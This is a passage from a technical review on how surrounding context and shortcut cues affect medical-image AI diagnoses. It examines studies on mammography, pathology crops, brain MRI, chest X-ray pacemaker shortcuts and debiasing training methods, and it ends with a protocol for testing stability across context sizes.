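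Someone has to decide for each diagnosis which surrounding tissue counts as evidence. We could defend the claim that the lesion contains all the evidence by drawing a larger region of interest that includes the ribs or supporting tissue, but we would still have to make that decision to know where to draw the boundary.

In breast screening, even tissue without a lesion seems to carry some information about cancer. Brennan, Gandomkar and colleagues (2018), in *Radiologists can detect the ‘gist’ of breast cancer before any overt signs*, showed 200 mammograms to 23 specialists for half a second each and asked how abnormal each one looked. They distinguished breasts with cancer from normal ones with a median AUC of 0.813. The AUC was 0.648 for the healthy breast of women with cancer in the other breast, and 0.555 for earlier mammograms of women who later developed cancer, which showed no visible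 sign of it even in hindsight.

Each image showed a single breast, so the specialists couldn't have noticed a difference between the two sides. Breast density also didn't differ significantly between the groups. The choice of images may partly explain the result for the opposite breast, because the normal mammograms came from an earlier screening round and the others from the round that found the cancer. The 0.555 result doesn't have this problem because it compares only earlier images, but it is also the weakest result. *Comparable prediction of breast cancer risk from a glimpse* (Raat, Farr and colleagues, 2021) also found a signal that was above chance but weak.

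*Reliability of radiologists' first impression when interpreting a screening mammogram* argues that such a signal can't come from one suspicious spot, because these images contain no overt sign of cancer. In *Inversion effects in the expert classification of mammograms and faces*, experienced radiologists judged mammograms more accurately upright than upside down. Turning an image removes nothing from a lesion, so this difference suggests that they use the whole image. Residents did equally well either way, so using the whole image may come with practice.

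Some context has a stable correlation with the diagnosis. The width of the chest is part of how radiologists define an enlarged heart, so that link can't break. A tumour's effect on the tissue next to it varies between patients, but it has no obvious reason to vary between hospitals. A marker in the corner of the film, by contrast, depends entirely on local habit. A model that looks only at the lesion can also rely on correlations that break, since scanner noise and staining affect the lesion too.

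### Cell types at four crop widths

*CytoFormer*'s crop test shows what might be lost under a strict rule. The paper used 500,000 cells for training and 100,000 for testing, from 10 organs and 17 cell types.

| Crop width | Tissue per pixel | Macro-F1 | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 28 micrometres | 0.125 micrometres | 79.1 | 86.1% |
| 56 micrometres | 0.25 micrometres | 83.3 | 87.2% |
| 112 micrometres | 0.5 micrometres | 82.5 | 86.6% |
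| 224 micrometres | 1 micrometre | 77.1 | 83.6% |

Every crop was resized to 224 pixels, so doubling a crop's width halves its resolution. A nucleus 8 micrometres across spans 64 pixels in the narrowest crop and 8 in the widest. The best width therefore balances context against resolution, and it would probably shift if the network accepted larger images.

The narrowest crop may have had little advantage in detail. Slide scanners commonly record about 0.25 micrometres per pixel, so enlarging a 28-micrometre crop to 224 pixels probably adds no information. If so, the step from 28 to 56 micrometres added context with almost no loss of resolution. Macro-F1 rose by 4.2 points and accuracy by only 1.1. Macro-F1 weights every cell type equally, so its larger rise suggests that the rarer types gained most.

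The decline beyond 56 micrometres is harder to interpret. Overlap between the training and test images can't easily explain it. In the main data set, the researchers kept training and test cells at least 112 micrometres apart, so crops 224 micrometres wide could still overlap. If they kept the same distance here, the overlap would have helped the widest crop, but that crop scored lowest. To find out whether distant tissue is unhelpful or the nucleus is too blurred, they could have given the network the 112-micrometre crop at 448 pixels, which keeps the detail of the 56-micrometre crop.

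The difference in results between 56 and 112 micrometres is small. It was statistically significant (p = 0.010), but the calculation resampled individual cells instead of whole slides, so the true uncertainty is probably larger.

### Two fields of view in brain scans

Jaume, Wang and Warfield (2026), in *Scale-Aware 3D Deep Learning for Robust Brain Metastasis Detection in Multimodal MRI*, varied the context without changing the resolution. They trained networks to find brain metastases, tumours that have spread to the brain from elsewhere in the body. One network took in cubes 96 millimetres wide and another took in cubes 64 millimetres wide, both at one millimetre per voxel (a three-dimensional pixel). Each network scanned the whole brain, and the researchers combined the two probabilities at every voxel:

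P = αP₉₆ + (1 − α)P₆₄

They chose α = 0.6, which gives slightly more weight to the wider view. As a control, they averaged two networks that both used 64-millimetre cubes, because averaging any two networks tends to cancel some of their errors. The table gives each method's best result on 97 patients with 667 metastases.

| Networks | F1 | Metastases found | False alarms per patient |
|---|---|---|---|
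| 64 mm | 0.413 | 48.4% | 5.9 |
| 96 mm | 0.515 | 62.4% | 5.5 |
| 64 mm and 64 mm | 0.496 | 52.3% | 4.0 |
| 96 mm and 64 mm | 0.593 | 55.9% | 2.3 |

The mixed pair beat the control pair by 0.096 in F1 (95% confidence interval 0.059 to 0.132), mainly because it raised fewer false alarms. The researchers caution that the second 64-millimetre network trained for only five epochs (passes through the data), while the main networks could train for up to 50. A fully trained control might have done better. The shorter training may matter less than it seems, because the five-epoch network alone reached an F1 of 0.433, slightly higher than its longer-trained counterpart.

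A pair of 96-millimetre networks would have been a more useful control, because the mixed pair contained a stronger network than the control pair did. The mixed pair improved on its better member by 0.078, and the control pair by 0.063. Most of the mixed pair's advantage could therefore come from having one network with a wide view, rather than from combining a wide view with a narrow one. Either explanation supports using more context, although a 96-millimetre cube also contains 3.4 times as many voxels, so the 96-millimetre network was trained on more healthy brain.

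There is no evidence yet that the gain carries over to other patients. The researchers chose the weights and thresholds on the same 97 patients. The official test on 179 other patients gave an F1 of 0.385, but it didn't evaluate the combination because an overwritten file had put identical weights into both networks.

### Language models and tissue coverage

Weihrauch, Buckley and colleagues (2026), in *How Seemingly Inconsequential Design Choices Dictate Performance of LLMs in Pathology*, gave GPT-5 random patches from whole tissue slides and asked it 934 questions about them. They varied the size, magnification and number of the patches, and measured coverage as

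(patch size / magnification) × number of patches

Earlier studies used 30 patches of 224 pixels at 20× magnification, which gives a coverage of 336. The recommended arrangement, 20 patches of 896 pixels at 10×, has a coverage of 1,792. Coverage adds up patch widths, so it understates the increase in tissue area, which is about 43-fold.

Wider coverage generally improved accuracy. Between those two arrangements, GPT-5's accuracy at naming the type of cancer rose from 23.8% to 39.5%, and its accuracy at naming the organ rose from 43.8% to 62.9%. On a separate collection not used to choose the settings, accuracy rose by 3.8 percentage points for GPT-5, 7.2 for Qwen 3.5 Plus and 23.4 for Gemini 3 Flash.

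But coverage didn't explain all of the differences. When the researchers fitted a curve to predict accuracy from coverage, organ recognition did better than predicted at low magnification, and prostate cancer grading did better than predicted at high magnification, probably because grading depends on finer cellular detail. Giving the model a mixture of magnifications didn't consistently help, unlike the mixture of views in the brain scans.

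This is weak evidence about the value of a lesion's surroundings. The patches came from random places on the slide, so wider coverage also makes a model's input more likely to include the tumour itself.

### Four tests for valid context

A better score with more context doesn't make the context valid, since a hospital marker at the edge of the image would improve the score too. Four tests together would be more informative:

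- Anatomy or biology gives a reason, stated in advance, why these surroundings should carry information about the disease.
- The gain from context survives at hospitals that supplied no training data. Researchers need to compare models with and without the context there, because both scores may fall.
- The gain disappears when researchers break the proposed link, for instance by replacing the tissue around a tumour with healthy tissue from the same slide. If the gain remains, the model must be using something else.
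- The prediction changes smoothly as the visible area grows, or jumps only when a relevant structure comes into view.

None of these tests is enough by itself. Researchers can easily think of a biological reason for a cue after finding it, and a cue that comes from a treatment every hospital uses will pass external validation. Smoothness is probably the weakest test. A network that relied on the overall brightness of the background might change its prediction smoothly as the context grew, while a good model of heart size would have to change its prediction abruptly once both sides of the chest became visible.

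### A pacemaker and an enlarged heart

*PRISM* (2025) notes that a pacemaker can be a treatment for an enlarged heart, so the association between the two should hold at most hospitals. But the link depends on a doctor's earlier decision, and the device isn't part of the heart-to-chest ratio. Relying on the pacemaker is most dangerous in borderline cases. *Generalization of Deep Convolutional Neural Networks* describes four X-rays on which two networks disagreed, and a radiologist judged all four to be borderline. Both networks closely associated pacemakers with enlarged hearts.

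In *Fast Diffusion-Based Counterfactuals for Shortcut Removal and Generation*, Weng, Pegios and colleagues (2023) deliberately varied the link between pacemakers and enlarged hearts. They trained three networks on CheXpert images in which 100%, 75% or 50% of the patients with an enlarged heart had a pacemaker. At 50%, the pacemaker was unrelated to the diagnosis. They tested each network on images with the same mix as its training set and on a balanced set of 388 images. They also used a generative model to remove the pacemakers from images.

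| Patients with an enlarged heart who had a pacemaker in training | AUC, same mix | AUC, balanced images | Average change in probability when the pacemaker disappeared |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 0.98 | 0.58 | −0.40 |
| 75% | 0.80 | 0.71 | −0.14 |
| 50% | 0.72 | 0.73 | +0.01 |

The first network depended on the pacemaker so heavily that it learned little about the heart. On balanced images, it did much worse than the network for which the pacemaker was never useful. A model that used the pacemaker as extra evidence should lose only the accuracy the device added when it stops being predictive.

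Even in the network trained on balanced data, adding or removing a pacemaker moved the probability up or down by 0.12 on average, so a change in a single edited image means little. The generator may also alter the heart along with the device. When *PRISM* used its generator to remove an enlarged heart, the pacemaker disappeared too, though it remained when the generator was used to remove fluid around the lungs. Weng and colleagues reduced this risk by confining the edits to a small area.

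If someone gradually widened the view around the heart, a network that used a pacemaker as evidence would presumably change its prediction abruptly when the device came into view. The sides of the chest would be a good reason for such a jump, but the pacemaker would not be if the task is to measure the heart.

### Tissue around a tumour

The biological case for using surrounding tissue as evidence is much stronger for tumours, which grow in clumps and change the tissue next to them. *CytoFormer*'s gain between 28 and 56 micrometres fits this.

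We lack evidence from other hospitals. *CytoFormer* did well on four outside collections, but the researchers used only 56-micrometre crops there, so we don't know whether the gain over narrower crops would hold. Tomaszewska and colleagues tested their networks only on PatchCamelyon.

In PatchCamelyon, only the central square determines the label, so some patches are labelled normal despite having tumour around the centre. A network that uses nearby tumour as evidence should do worse on these patches than a network trained on the centre alone, and better on patches where the centre and surroundings agree. If it did better on both kinds of patch, its gain would have to come from something other than the presence of nearby tumour.

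*CytoFormer*'s scores rise and then fall without sudden jumps, but they are averages over 100,000 cells and could hide erratic predictions for single cells. They also cover only four widths and come from separately trained networks. On PatchCamelyon, some predictions did swing back and forth, though the black border may have caused part of that. Nearby tissue is therefore a plausible source of valid evidence, but nobody has shown that these networks used it validly.

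### The case for using a stable cue

Some would object that these tests are too strict. If a cue consistently improves accuracy, patients benefit whether or not it is part of the disease, and forbidding it leads to more wrong diagnoses. For instance, excluding everything outside the optic disc would discard evidence of nerve-fibre damage in glaucoma.

The pacemaker experiment gives this view some support. The network trained with the 75% link had an AUC of 0.80 on images where the link held and 0.71 on balanced images where it didn't. The network that had never been able to use the link scored 0.73 on the same balanced images. That difference of 0.02 is too small to mean much in a set of 388, so using a moderately reliable cue seems to have done little harm to performance.

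Doctors also reason from correlated facts. Badgeley, Zech and colleagues (2019), in *Deep learning predicts hip fracture using confounding patient and healthcare variables*, used 23,602 hip X-rays, 3% of which showed a fracture. A model that used only the X-ray had an AUC of 0.78. Adding facts about the patient, such as age and a recent fall, raised it to 0.86. Adding facts about the hospital's procedures, such as the scanner and whether staff had marked the order as a priority, raised it to 0.91.

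A cue isn't valid evidence if the model uses it instead of signs of the disease. When Badgeley and colleagues compared patients with and without fractures who were similar in all these respects, the AUC of the X-ray model fell from 0.78 to 0.52, which is no better than chance. The matched patients may have been harder to tell apart for other reasons, but a doctor who already knows the patient's history would learn almost nothing from such a model. Models don't have to rely on these facts. Another group's hip fracture model kept an AUC of 0.99 after matching, although Badgeley and colleagues had fewer facts to match on.

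It also fails if the doctor counts the same evidence twice. Suppose 3% of patients have a fracture, a recent fall triples the odds, and the signs on the X-ray multiply them by 10. The odds are then 3/97 × 3 × 10 = 0.93, a probability of 48%. If the model has already inferred the fall from the image and the doctor adjusts for it again, the odds triple to 2.78 and the probability rises to 74%.

Badgeley and colleagues simulated this double counting by combining the X-ray model's output with the patient's details as if the two were independent. The AUC was 0.84, compared with 0.86 for a model that accounted for the overlap. The loss is small, but double counting could make the probabilities far too high while barely changing the AUC.

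A cue can be stable only because doctors behave in a certain way, and the model may change that behaviour. One network predicted from the X-ray whether staff had marked the order as a priority, with an AUC of 0.79. The predictions of a fracture model that uses this information partly reflect the staff's suspicion. If staff started to set priorities according to the model's output, the cue would no longer reflect independent human judgement.

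## Training methods that aim to reduce reliance on context

A developer who decides that some of the context is a shortcut can train a network to rely on it less by cutting it out of the images, varying it so that it stops predicting the label, or changing the training objective. Each approach has worked in at least one experiment, mostly on cues that the researchers had planted or labelled beforehand. None of these experiments tested whether a diagnosis stays the same when the image shows more or less of the surroundings.

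### Cropping or segmenting first

The most direct remedy is to remove everything outside the region of interest and train on what remains. This requires an outline or box around the region in every image, including images of future patients, so a second program usually has to find the organ or lesion first.

In 2020, Bissoto and colleagues tried to reduce reliance on context in skin lesion images by replacing the skin around each lesion with a plain background. They also built "trap sets" to expose any reliance on artefacts such as rulers and ink marks. The artefacts correlated with malignancy more strongly than usual in the training images, and the correlation was reversed in the test images, so a network that had learned to use the artefacts would do badly on the test.

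A ResNet18 trained on complete images had an AUC of 0.447 on the trap test, which is worse than guessing. The plain background raised the AUC to 0.624, but on the Atlas, the outside teaching collection, it lowered the AUC slightly, from 0.722 to 0.705. A larger network, Inception-v4, gained less on the trap test (0.526 to 0.558) and lost more on the Atlas (0.785 to 0.724). The plain background apparently removed some useful information along with some shortcuts, although errors in the Atlas's computer-drawn outlines may account for part of the loss.

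Cropping can easily remove valid context. A crop around the heart removes the chest width that radiologists compare the heart with, and a crop around the optic disc removes most of the nerve fibre layer.

Cropping can also leave shortcuts in place. Bissoto and colleagues point out that hair, gel bubbles and rulers often lie on top of the lesion. In chest X-rays, most of the 49 regions that Zech and colleagues examined were enough to identify the hospital, so a tight crop would still reveal it. The crop itself can become a cue, as the size of the cut-out did in the glaucoma experiment on Chákṣu.

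*Preventing Shortcut Learning in Medical Image Analysis through Intermediate Layer Knowledge Distillation* describes a chest X-ray pipeline by Ahmed and colleagues that combines cropping, normalisation and rotation. The pipeline reduced the influence of biases in tests on both internal and external images, but designing one requires some idea of the likely shortcuts.

### Varying the context during training

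Developers can also change random parts of the image during training, which requires neither masks nor a list of shortcuts. Cutout blanks out a random patch, while CutMix fills the patch with a piece of another training image.

The distillation paper compares the two on ResNet-18 networks that detect pneumothorax in CheXpert images. The researchers added one of three synthetic cues to every diseased training image: faint noise across the image, a small square in a fixed place, or a small square in a random place. In the test images, the cue was equally common in diseased and healthy patients. The researchers measured the gap in recall between diseased patients with the cue and those without it. A gap of 1 means the network found every diseased patient with the cue and missed every diseased patient without it.

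With ordinary training, the gap was 1.00 for the noise, 1.00 for the fixed square and 0.99 for the randomly placed square. Cutout slightly reduced only the gap for the randomly placed square, to 0.83. CutMix reduced the gap to 0.50 for the fixed square and 0.13 for the randomly placed one, but left it at 0.99 for the noise.

Cutout masks a random patch, which often misses a small square cue, so the cue stays visible in many training images. CutMix can paste the square into an image of a healthy patient, which weakens the link between the square and the disease. Noise covers the whole image, so whatever remains visible still includes the square.

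Neither method strictly restricts context, because the random patch can cover the lesion. To target context size, a developer could leave the region of interest intact and choose a new context size for each image on every pass through the data. The network would adapt to the border and couldn't rely on distant tissue being visible, but it would also be discouraged from using valid context. Related methods include off-centre cropping, which evened out the accuracy of skin lesion outlines across the image, and Cooke and colleagues' training on edited X-rays, which varied the diseases rather than the surroundings.

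### An adversary that compares heatmaps with lung masks

Batchuluun and colleagues published two methods, in June and August 2026, that keep the chest X-rays whole and try to shift the network's heatmap onto the lungs. Both methods need a lung mask for every training image but not for new patients, and neither makes the finished network larger or slower.

In the June study, Batchuluun and colleagues added a second, small network called a discriminator. For each X-ray, the classifier produces a diagnosis and a class activation map for the correct class. The discriminator receives either a heatmap of this kind or a real lung mask, and estimates the probability D that it is a real mask. Training alternates between two steps. First the discriminator learns to tell masks from heatmaps. Then the researchers hold it fixed while the classifier learns to minimise

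L = −ln p − 0.5 ln D(H)

where p is the probability that the classifier gives the correct diagnosis and H is its heatmap. Suppose the discriminator gives a heatmap a 10% chance of being a real mask. The second term is then 0.5 × 2.30 = 1.15, about the same penalty as for giving the correct diagnosis a probability of only 32%.

The discriminator does not receive the X-ray, so it can learn only what lung masks generally look like, not whether a heatmap matches the patient's lungs. A heatmap that it could not distinguish from a real lung mask would mark both lungs evenly, even if the pneumonia were in one corner of one lung.

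### A penalty on attention outside the lungs

In the August study, Batchuluun and colleagues dropped the discriminator and penalised the heatmap directly:

L_cam = max(0, E_out − E_in)

E_in and E_out are the heatmap's totals inside and outside the lungs. The penalty is zero whenever at least half of the heatmap's total is inside. Both papers report that DenseNet121 with ordinary training already had well over half of its heatmap inside the lungs on average. The penalty would therefore have affected mainly unusual images or the early stages of training.

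A second penalty aims to stop the network from depending too much on one kind of visual evidence. The researchers black out everything except the lungs and make three versions of the result: one blurred to weaken texture, one cut into 16 tiles and shuffled to disturb shape, and one at half brightness. For each version k, they calculate how far the score for the correct class falls below its score on the complete X-ray, Δ_k = y − y_k. They then penalise differences between the three falls:

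L_dom = Σ (Δ_k − Δ̄)²

The score for the complete X-ray, y, appears in every Δ_k and in their average, so it cancels, and the penalty equals Σ (y_k − ȳ)², where ȳ is the average score of the three altered versions. The penalty therefore only trains the network to score the altered versions alike and does not directly train it to diagnose from the lungs. A network that gave every lungs-only image the same score would have a penalty of zero. There is also no obvious medical reason why texture, shape and brightness should matter equally.

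The training loss was the usual loss plus both penalties, each with a weight of 0.5. Neither penalty was tested without the other, so we can't tell which one produced the results.

### Results of the two chest X-ray studies

The table shows the results for DenseNet121. Higher is better except where marked.

| Study | Measure | Ordinary training | New training |
|---|---|---|---|
| June | F1 | 0.898 | 0.926 |
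| June | Share of heatmap outside the lungs (lower is better) | 0.325 | 0.270 |
| June | Rotated copies with a different diagnosis (lower is better) | 0.118 | 0.098 |
| August | F1 | 0.899 | 0.931 |
| August | Share of heatmap inside the lungs | 0.904 | 0.936 |
| August | 1 minus the change in output between altered views | 0.894 | 0.914 |
| August | Similarity of heatmaps after slight changes to the image | 0.694 | 0.756 |
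| August | Balance between texture, shape and brightness | 0.698 | 0.749 |

F1 rose in all nine networks tested in each study, by 0.020 to 0.032 in the June study and by 0.021 to 0.032 in the August study. In both studies, DenseNet121's recall rose from 85.0% to 93.4% for COVID-19 but fell from 92.6% to 89.8% for other lung opacities. The researchers noticed that in some misclassified images the heatmap had shrunk to a small part of the lung and missed other important areas.

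The heatmap results are weak evidence that the networks relied less on context, because the training directly targeted the heatmap. There are at least two ways a network can improve its heatmap and still use the margins. The training uses only the heatmap for the correct class, but the diagnosis depends on how the scores of all four classes compare. A hospital marker could lower the scores of the other three classes without appearing in that heatmap. Information from outside the lungs can also reach the grid cells over the lungs through their receptive fields, and it would then appear in the heatmap as coming from the lungs.

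The rotation result is more informative, since neither term in the June training loss involves rotation. The share of rotated copies that received a different diagnosis from the original image fell by about two percentage points in all nine networks. But rotation moves the lungs too, so the improvement may have little to do with context.

### Copies, sources and inconsistent tables

Both studies used the COVID-19 Radiography Database, which has 21,165 X-rays but only 1,345 of viral pneumonia and 3,616 of COVID-19. The researchers brought every class to 5,000 images by discarding some from the larger classes and adding flipped, rotated, brightened or blurred copies to the smaller ones. Nearly three-quarters of the viral pneumonia images were copies. The researchers split the 20,000 images into two halves only after adding the copies. They trained on one half and tested on most of the other,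 then swapped the halves.

Neither paper rules out that copies of the same X-ray ended up in both the training and test halves. The June paper describes the test set as separate from training, but it doesn't mention keeping copies, or images from one patient, in the same half. If the researchers spread the copies evenly over the originals and split the images at random, about 85% of the viral pneumonia test images and about 28% of the COVID-19 test images would have another version in the training half.

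Such overlap would probably inflate the F1 scores with both ordinary and new training, so it can't explain the gain by itself. But it rewards memorising individual X-rays, and the new training might simply have helped the networks do that. Splitting the original images by patient and adding copies only to the training set would rule this out.

The August paper describes the collection as coming from several hospitals, data sets and countries, but neither paper checks whether the sources differ between diseases. If they do, a network could predict the disease from traces of the source, as with COVIDx. Traces such as contrast and sharpness also affect how the lungs look, so a heatmap inside the lungs wouldn't show that the network had stopped using them. Neither study tested its networks on a separate collection, a limitation that the researchers acknowledge.

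There are also unexplained patterns in the published tables:

- The counts of right and wrong answers cover 2,000 images, although each test set had 9,000.
- The two new training methods gave identical counts for every COVID-19 and lung opacity image, and differed only in how they divided normal and viral pneumonia images between those two classes.
- With ordinary training, the six previously published networks in the August paper each have an F1 exactly 0.003 below that of a different network in the same position in the June paper's table.
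- In all 18 rows of August results, the share of the heatmap inside the lungs is within 0.008 of F1, although the two measure unrelated things.
- For the six published networks in the August paper, the scores for heatmap similarity and for balance between visual factors are identical to three decimal places.

These patterns would be surprising from separately trained networks, and the papers don't comment on them. The researchers report that the F1 gains were statistically significant (p = 0.012 in June and 0.026 in August), but they don't say how many measurements they compared, and a two-way split gives only two F1 scores per method. Their code is public, so others could rerun the experiments. Until someone does, the gain from 0.899 to 0.931 is too uncertain to support a choice of training method.

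### Separating disease features from confounder features

Another family of methods works on the list of numbers that the encoder produces. Müller and Berens split this list into two parts, z₁ for the disease and z₂ for a known confounder, and trained a separate classification head on each. They then added a penalty for any statistical dependence D between the two parts:

L = L_cls + λD(z₁, z₂)

L_cls is the average classification loss for the two labels, and λ sets the strength of the penalty. Training requires a confounder label for every image but no masks.

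The researchers compared several measures of dependence between z₁ and z₂. Distance correlation measures whether images that are far apart in z₁ also tend to be far apart in z₂. MINE trains an extra network to estimate how much information the two parts share. The benchmark also included adversarial training, in which the encoder learns to make the confounder hard to predict, and rebalancing, which repeats images with rare combinations of labels.

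One medical task was detecting fluid around the lungs in CheXpert, with the patient's sex as the confounder. The researchers strengthened this natural confounder by choosing images so that sex and diagnosis matched in 95% of cases. The other medical task was finding drusen, small deposits under the retina, in cross-sectional scans of the eye. Its confounder was synthetic, a filter that weakened a narrow band of spatial frequencies. The "reversed" columns give the AUC on test images with the opposite correlation.

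| Training | Fluid, balanced images | Fluid, reversed | Drusen, reversed | Sex predicted from z₁ | Minutes of training (fluid) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 0.79 | 0.46 | 0.74 | 85% | 6 |
| Rebalancing | 0.88 | 0.84 | 0.90 | 67% | 2 |
| Adversarial | 0.83 | 0.64 | 0.93 | 69% | 19 |
| Distance correlation | 0.79 | 0.49 | 0.88 | 76% | 14 |
| Distance correlation and rebalancing | 0.88 | 0.85 | 0.98 | 54% | 3 |
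| MINE | 0.88 | 0.85 | 0.97 | 52% | 52 |

For the chest X-rays, rebalancing alone did almost as well as any other method. Separating the features mainly removed information about sex from z₁ (50% would be chance level) and didn't clearly improve AUC. Separation helped more with drusen, where the confounder was artificial.

Distance correlation may have needed rebalancing because it trains z₁ and z₂ to predict their labels while staying independent of each other, and these aims conflict on unbalanced data. If z₁ predicts the disease, z₂ predicts sex, and the two labels nearly always match, z₁ and z₂ can't be independent. But MINE did well without rebalancing, so this conflict isn't the whole explanation.

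The third measure of dependence in the benchmark, maximum mean discrepancy, did poorly. Müller and Berens suspect that it is sensitive to how the features are distributed. A simpler explanation is that their formula compares the distributions of z₁ and z₂ rather than measuring their dependence, so it would be close to zero even if z₂ were an exact copy of z₁. In the drusen experiment, combining this measure with rebalancing made the confounder easier to predict from z₁ than ordinary training did (96% against 84%).

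The benchmark's results are more encouraging than those of the 2020 skin lesion study, in which Bissoto and colleagues used adversarial training to remove seven artefacts at once. For ResNet18, this raised the AUC on the trap test only from 0.447 to 0.514. AUCs were higher on the Atlas, rising from 0.722 to 0.760 on close-up images and from 0.658 to 0.682 on ordinary clinical photographs. Using about ten times as many images didn't help, nor did giving the artefact classifiers more layers. They concluded that the methods of the time weren't ready for skin lesion models.

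These figures may overstate the progress since then, because Müller and Berens studied an easier problem with one known confounder. Rebalancing gets much harder as the number of confounders grows. Seven artefacts, each present or absent, and two diagnoses make 2⁸ = 256 groups, and Bissoto and colleagues had 2,594 images to cover them. Müller and Berens also caution that a network may switch to another shortcut when it loses the first.

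### Learning from a teacher trained on cleaner data

Distillation avoids the need to label a confounder in every image. In the 2025 distillation study, the researchers first trained a "teacher" network on 20% of the images, without the planted cue. They then trained a "student" on the remaining images, which contained it. Small classifiers attached to several layers of both networks predict the diagnosis from what each layer has computed so far. As well as learning the labels, the student has to match the teacher's predictions at these layers:

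L = L_CE + Σ KL(student's prediction at layer i, teacher's prediction at layer i)

L_CE is the usual classification loss, and KL is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which is zero when two predictions are the same. If the student becomes confident in an early layer because it has detected noise, its prediction there will differ from the teacher's, and the loss will rise.

When every diseased training image contained a cue, distillation reduced the gap in recall on CheXpert to 0.38 for noise, 0.08 for the fixed square and 0.04 for the randomly placed square. The next table gives the AUC for pneumothorax on MIMIC-CXR images, which came from another institution and had no planted cues.

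| Training | Noise | Fixed square | Randomly placed square |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary, without the cue | 0.737 | 0.737 | 0.737 |
| Ordinary, with the cue | 0.461 | 0.548 | 0.688 |
| CutMix, with the cue | 0.526 | 0.692 | 0.724 |
| Distillation, with the cue | 0.733 | 0.759 | 0.763 |

Matching the intermediate layers was essential. When the student matched only the teacher's final output, the gap in recall for the fixed square was 0.66. Matching five layers worked about as well as matching all 17. The advantage over ordinary training was smaller when the cue was less reliable. With a correlation of 75%, distillation only reduced the gap for noise from 0.45 to 0.36.

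The main difficulty is finding clean data for the teacher. A teacher trained on just 56 ISIC skin photographs still reduced the bias considerably. But in the CheXpert experiments, performance got noticeably worse when the noise or the fixed square appeared in only 5% of the teacher's diseased images. The randomly placed square did little harm even at 15%. Developers therefore most need to clear the teacher's images of the cues that networks learn most easily.

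The study tested only synthetic shortcuts. Besides noise and squares, it used computer-generated brain scans with small changes in shape that matched the disease label 65% of the time. The pneumothorax images probably also contained a real shortcut, since many patients with a collapsed lung have a chest drain. If the teacher's training set included images with drains, the teacher could have learned to rely on them and passed that reliance to the student.

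### Were any of these methods tested across context sizes?

| Method | Extra information needed | What the researchers tested |
|---|---|---|
| Plain background | Lesion outlines for all images | AUC on trap sets and an outside collection |
| Cutout and CutMix | None | AUC, and recall with and without a planted cue |
| Heatmap adversary | Lung masks for training | F1, heatmaps, and diagnoses after rotation |
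| Penalty outside the lungs | Lung masks for training | F1, heatmaps, and outputs for altered views |
| Feature separation | A label for the confounder | AUC under changed correlations, and traces of the confounder in the features |
| Distillation | A small, clean data set | AUC, and recall with and without a planted cue |

The heatmap similarity score in the August study comes closest to a test of context size, because the slight changes to the image included cropping. However, the score compares heatmaps rather than diagnoses, and it combines cropping with changes in rotation, brightness and noise. Batchuluun and colleagues proposed a background-changing test in June but report no results from it.

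Better accuracy on reversed correlations doesn't guarantee stability across context sizes. A network that no longer uses the patient's sex to detect fluid might still change its diagnosis when a black border appears. Training it to ignore the border might make the diagnosis more stable but not more accurate. The COVID-19 Radiography Database includes lung masks, so researchers could gradually shrink the area shown around the lungs and count how often each network's predictions change, comparing networks trained with and without the new penalties.

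## What clinical validation should test

Whatever training method a developer uses, clinical validation should test whether the finished product's diagnoses stay stable when the surrounding context varies about as much as it does in practice. The PatchCamelyon experiment is a poor model for this test because it used tissue images that were 89% black, which no hospital produces.

### Where context varies in practice

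Radiographers lower the patient's radiation dose by narrowing the X-ray beam to the part of the body they want to see, which is called collimation. One chest X-ray may include the shoulders and upper abdomen, while another stops just outside the ribs.

The operator of a CT scanner chooses the field of view. The images are usually 512 × 512 pixels regardless of the field of view, so each pixel is 0.68 millimetres wide with a 350-millimetre field and 0.49 millimetres wide with a 250-millimetre field. The narrower field both removes some of the surroundings and makes the lesion 40% wider in pixels.

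Pathology software cuts a slide into a grid of patches. If the grid shifts by half a patch, cells from the middle of one patch end up at the edge of another, with different tissue around them. The grid's position may depend on where the technician placed the tissue on the glass, which has nothing to do with the disease.

In some products, a doctor draws a box around the lesion, and two doctors will rarely draw the same box. Other products use a detection program to find and crop the lesion. An update to that program can change the context even if the diagnostic network stays the same.

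Sometimes a prediction flips because the image no longer contains the evidence for it. If tight collimation cuts off the lowest part of the lungs, where fluid tends to collect first, a model may no longer detect a small effusion. A radiologist would lack the same evidence, and the remedy is another X-ray.

### Twenty cancers out of 400

A hypothetical tool estimates from a photograph whether a mole is a melanoma. A doctor draws a box around the mole, and the tool analyses the area inside it. Researchers test the tool on 400 melanomas and 3,600 harmless moles, using several boxes for each, all within the range doctors normally draw. For 20 of the melanomas, the predicted class changes with the box.

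The rate is p = 20/400 = 5%. The 95% Wilson interval, which works better for small percentages than the usual "plus or minus" formula, is

(p + z²/2n ± z√(p(1 − p)/n + z²/4n²)) / (1 + z²/n)

With n = 400, the 95% confidence interval (z = 1.96) runs from about 3.3% to 7.6%. So out of 1,000 similar melanomas, roughly 33 to 76 would get a diagnosis that depends on the box.

The effect on missed cancers depends on which way the predictions flip. Suppose the tool finds 340 of the 400 melanomas (85%) with a standard box. If all 20 flipped predictions change from "melanoma" to "harmless" with the tightest box, the tool finds 320 (80%). If 12 change that way and 8 change the other way, it finds 336 (84%).

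In the second case, the tool detects only four fewer cancers overall with the tight box, so recall barely changes. But whether it detects the cancer in those 20 patients depends on how tightly someone drew the box.

Even in the first case, the AUC can barely change. Suppose each of the 20 melanomas scores above 95% of the harmless moles with the standard box but above only 85% of them with the tight one. If no other melanoma changes rank, the AUC falls by 20/400 × 0.10 = 0.005, perhaps from 0.920 to 0.915. If the tool's threshold lies between the 85% and 95% levels, it misses all 20 melanomas when the tight box is used.

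External validation usually uses only one version of each image, so it can't show whether a prediction changes when the image includes more or less of the surrounding context. It can also miss a shortcut that appears in both the training and validation hospitals' images, such as ink that doctors draw around suspicious moles.

In its draft guidance *Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Device Software Functions* (2025), the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) warns medical device manufacturers that spurious correlations may be particularly hard to identify when the development and validation data contain the same confounders. FDA generally recommends test data from sites that supplied no development data, and suggests that at least three geographically diverse US sites may be appropriate. But data from three hospitals that all mark moles with ink would still not reveal that a model relies on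 the ink.

### A protocol for testing context

For the melanoma tool, a test could proceed as follows:

1. State the region of interest and the permitted context. The region might be the mole and its border. The surrounding skin could be permitted, because doctors compare a mole with the skin around it, but ink marks and rulers could not.
2. Fix the context sizes before running the model. Ten doctors could each crop the same 100 photographs, and the test could cover the range that includes 90% of their crops. It should include the smallest and largest sizes, the standard size and a few in between.
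3. Lock the model, including its threshold and the way it prepares images. If the developer changes any of these after seeing the results, the test needs new patients.
4. Run the locked model at every size, preparing the images exactly as the product would.
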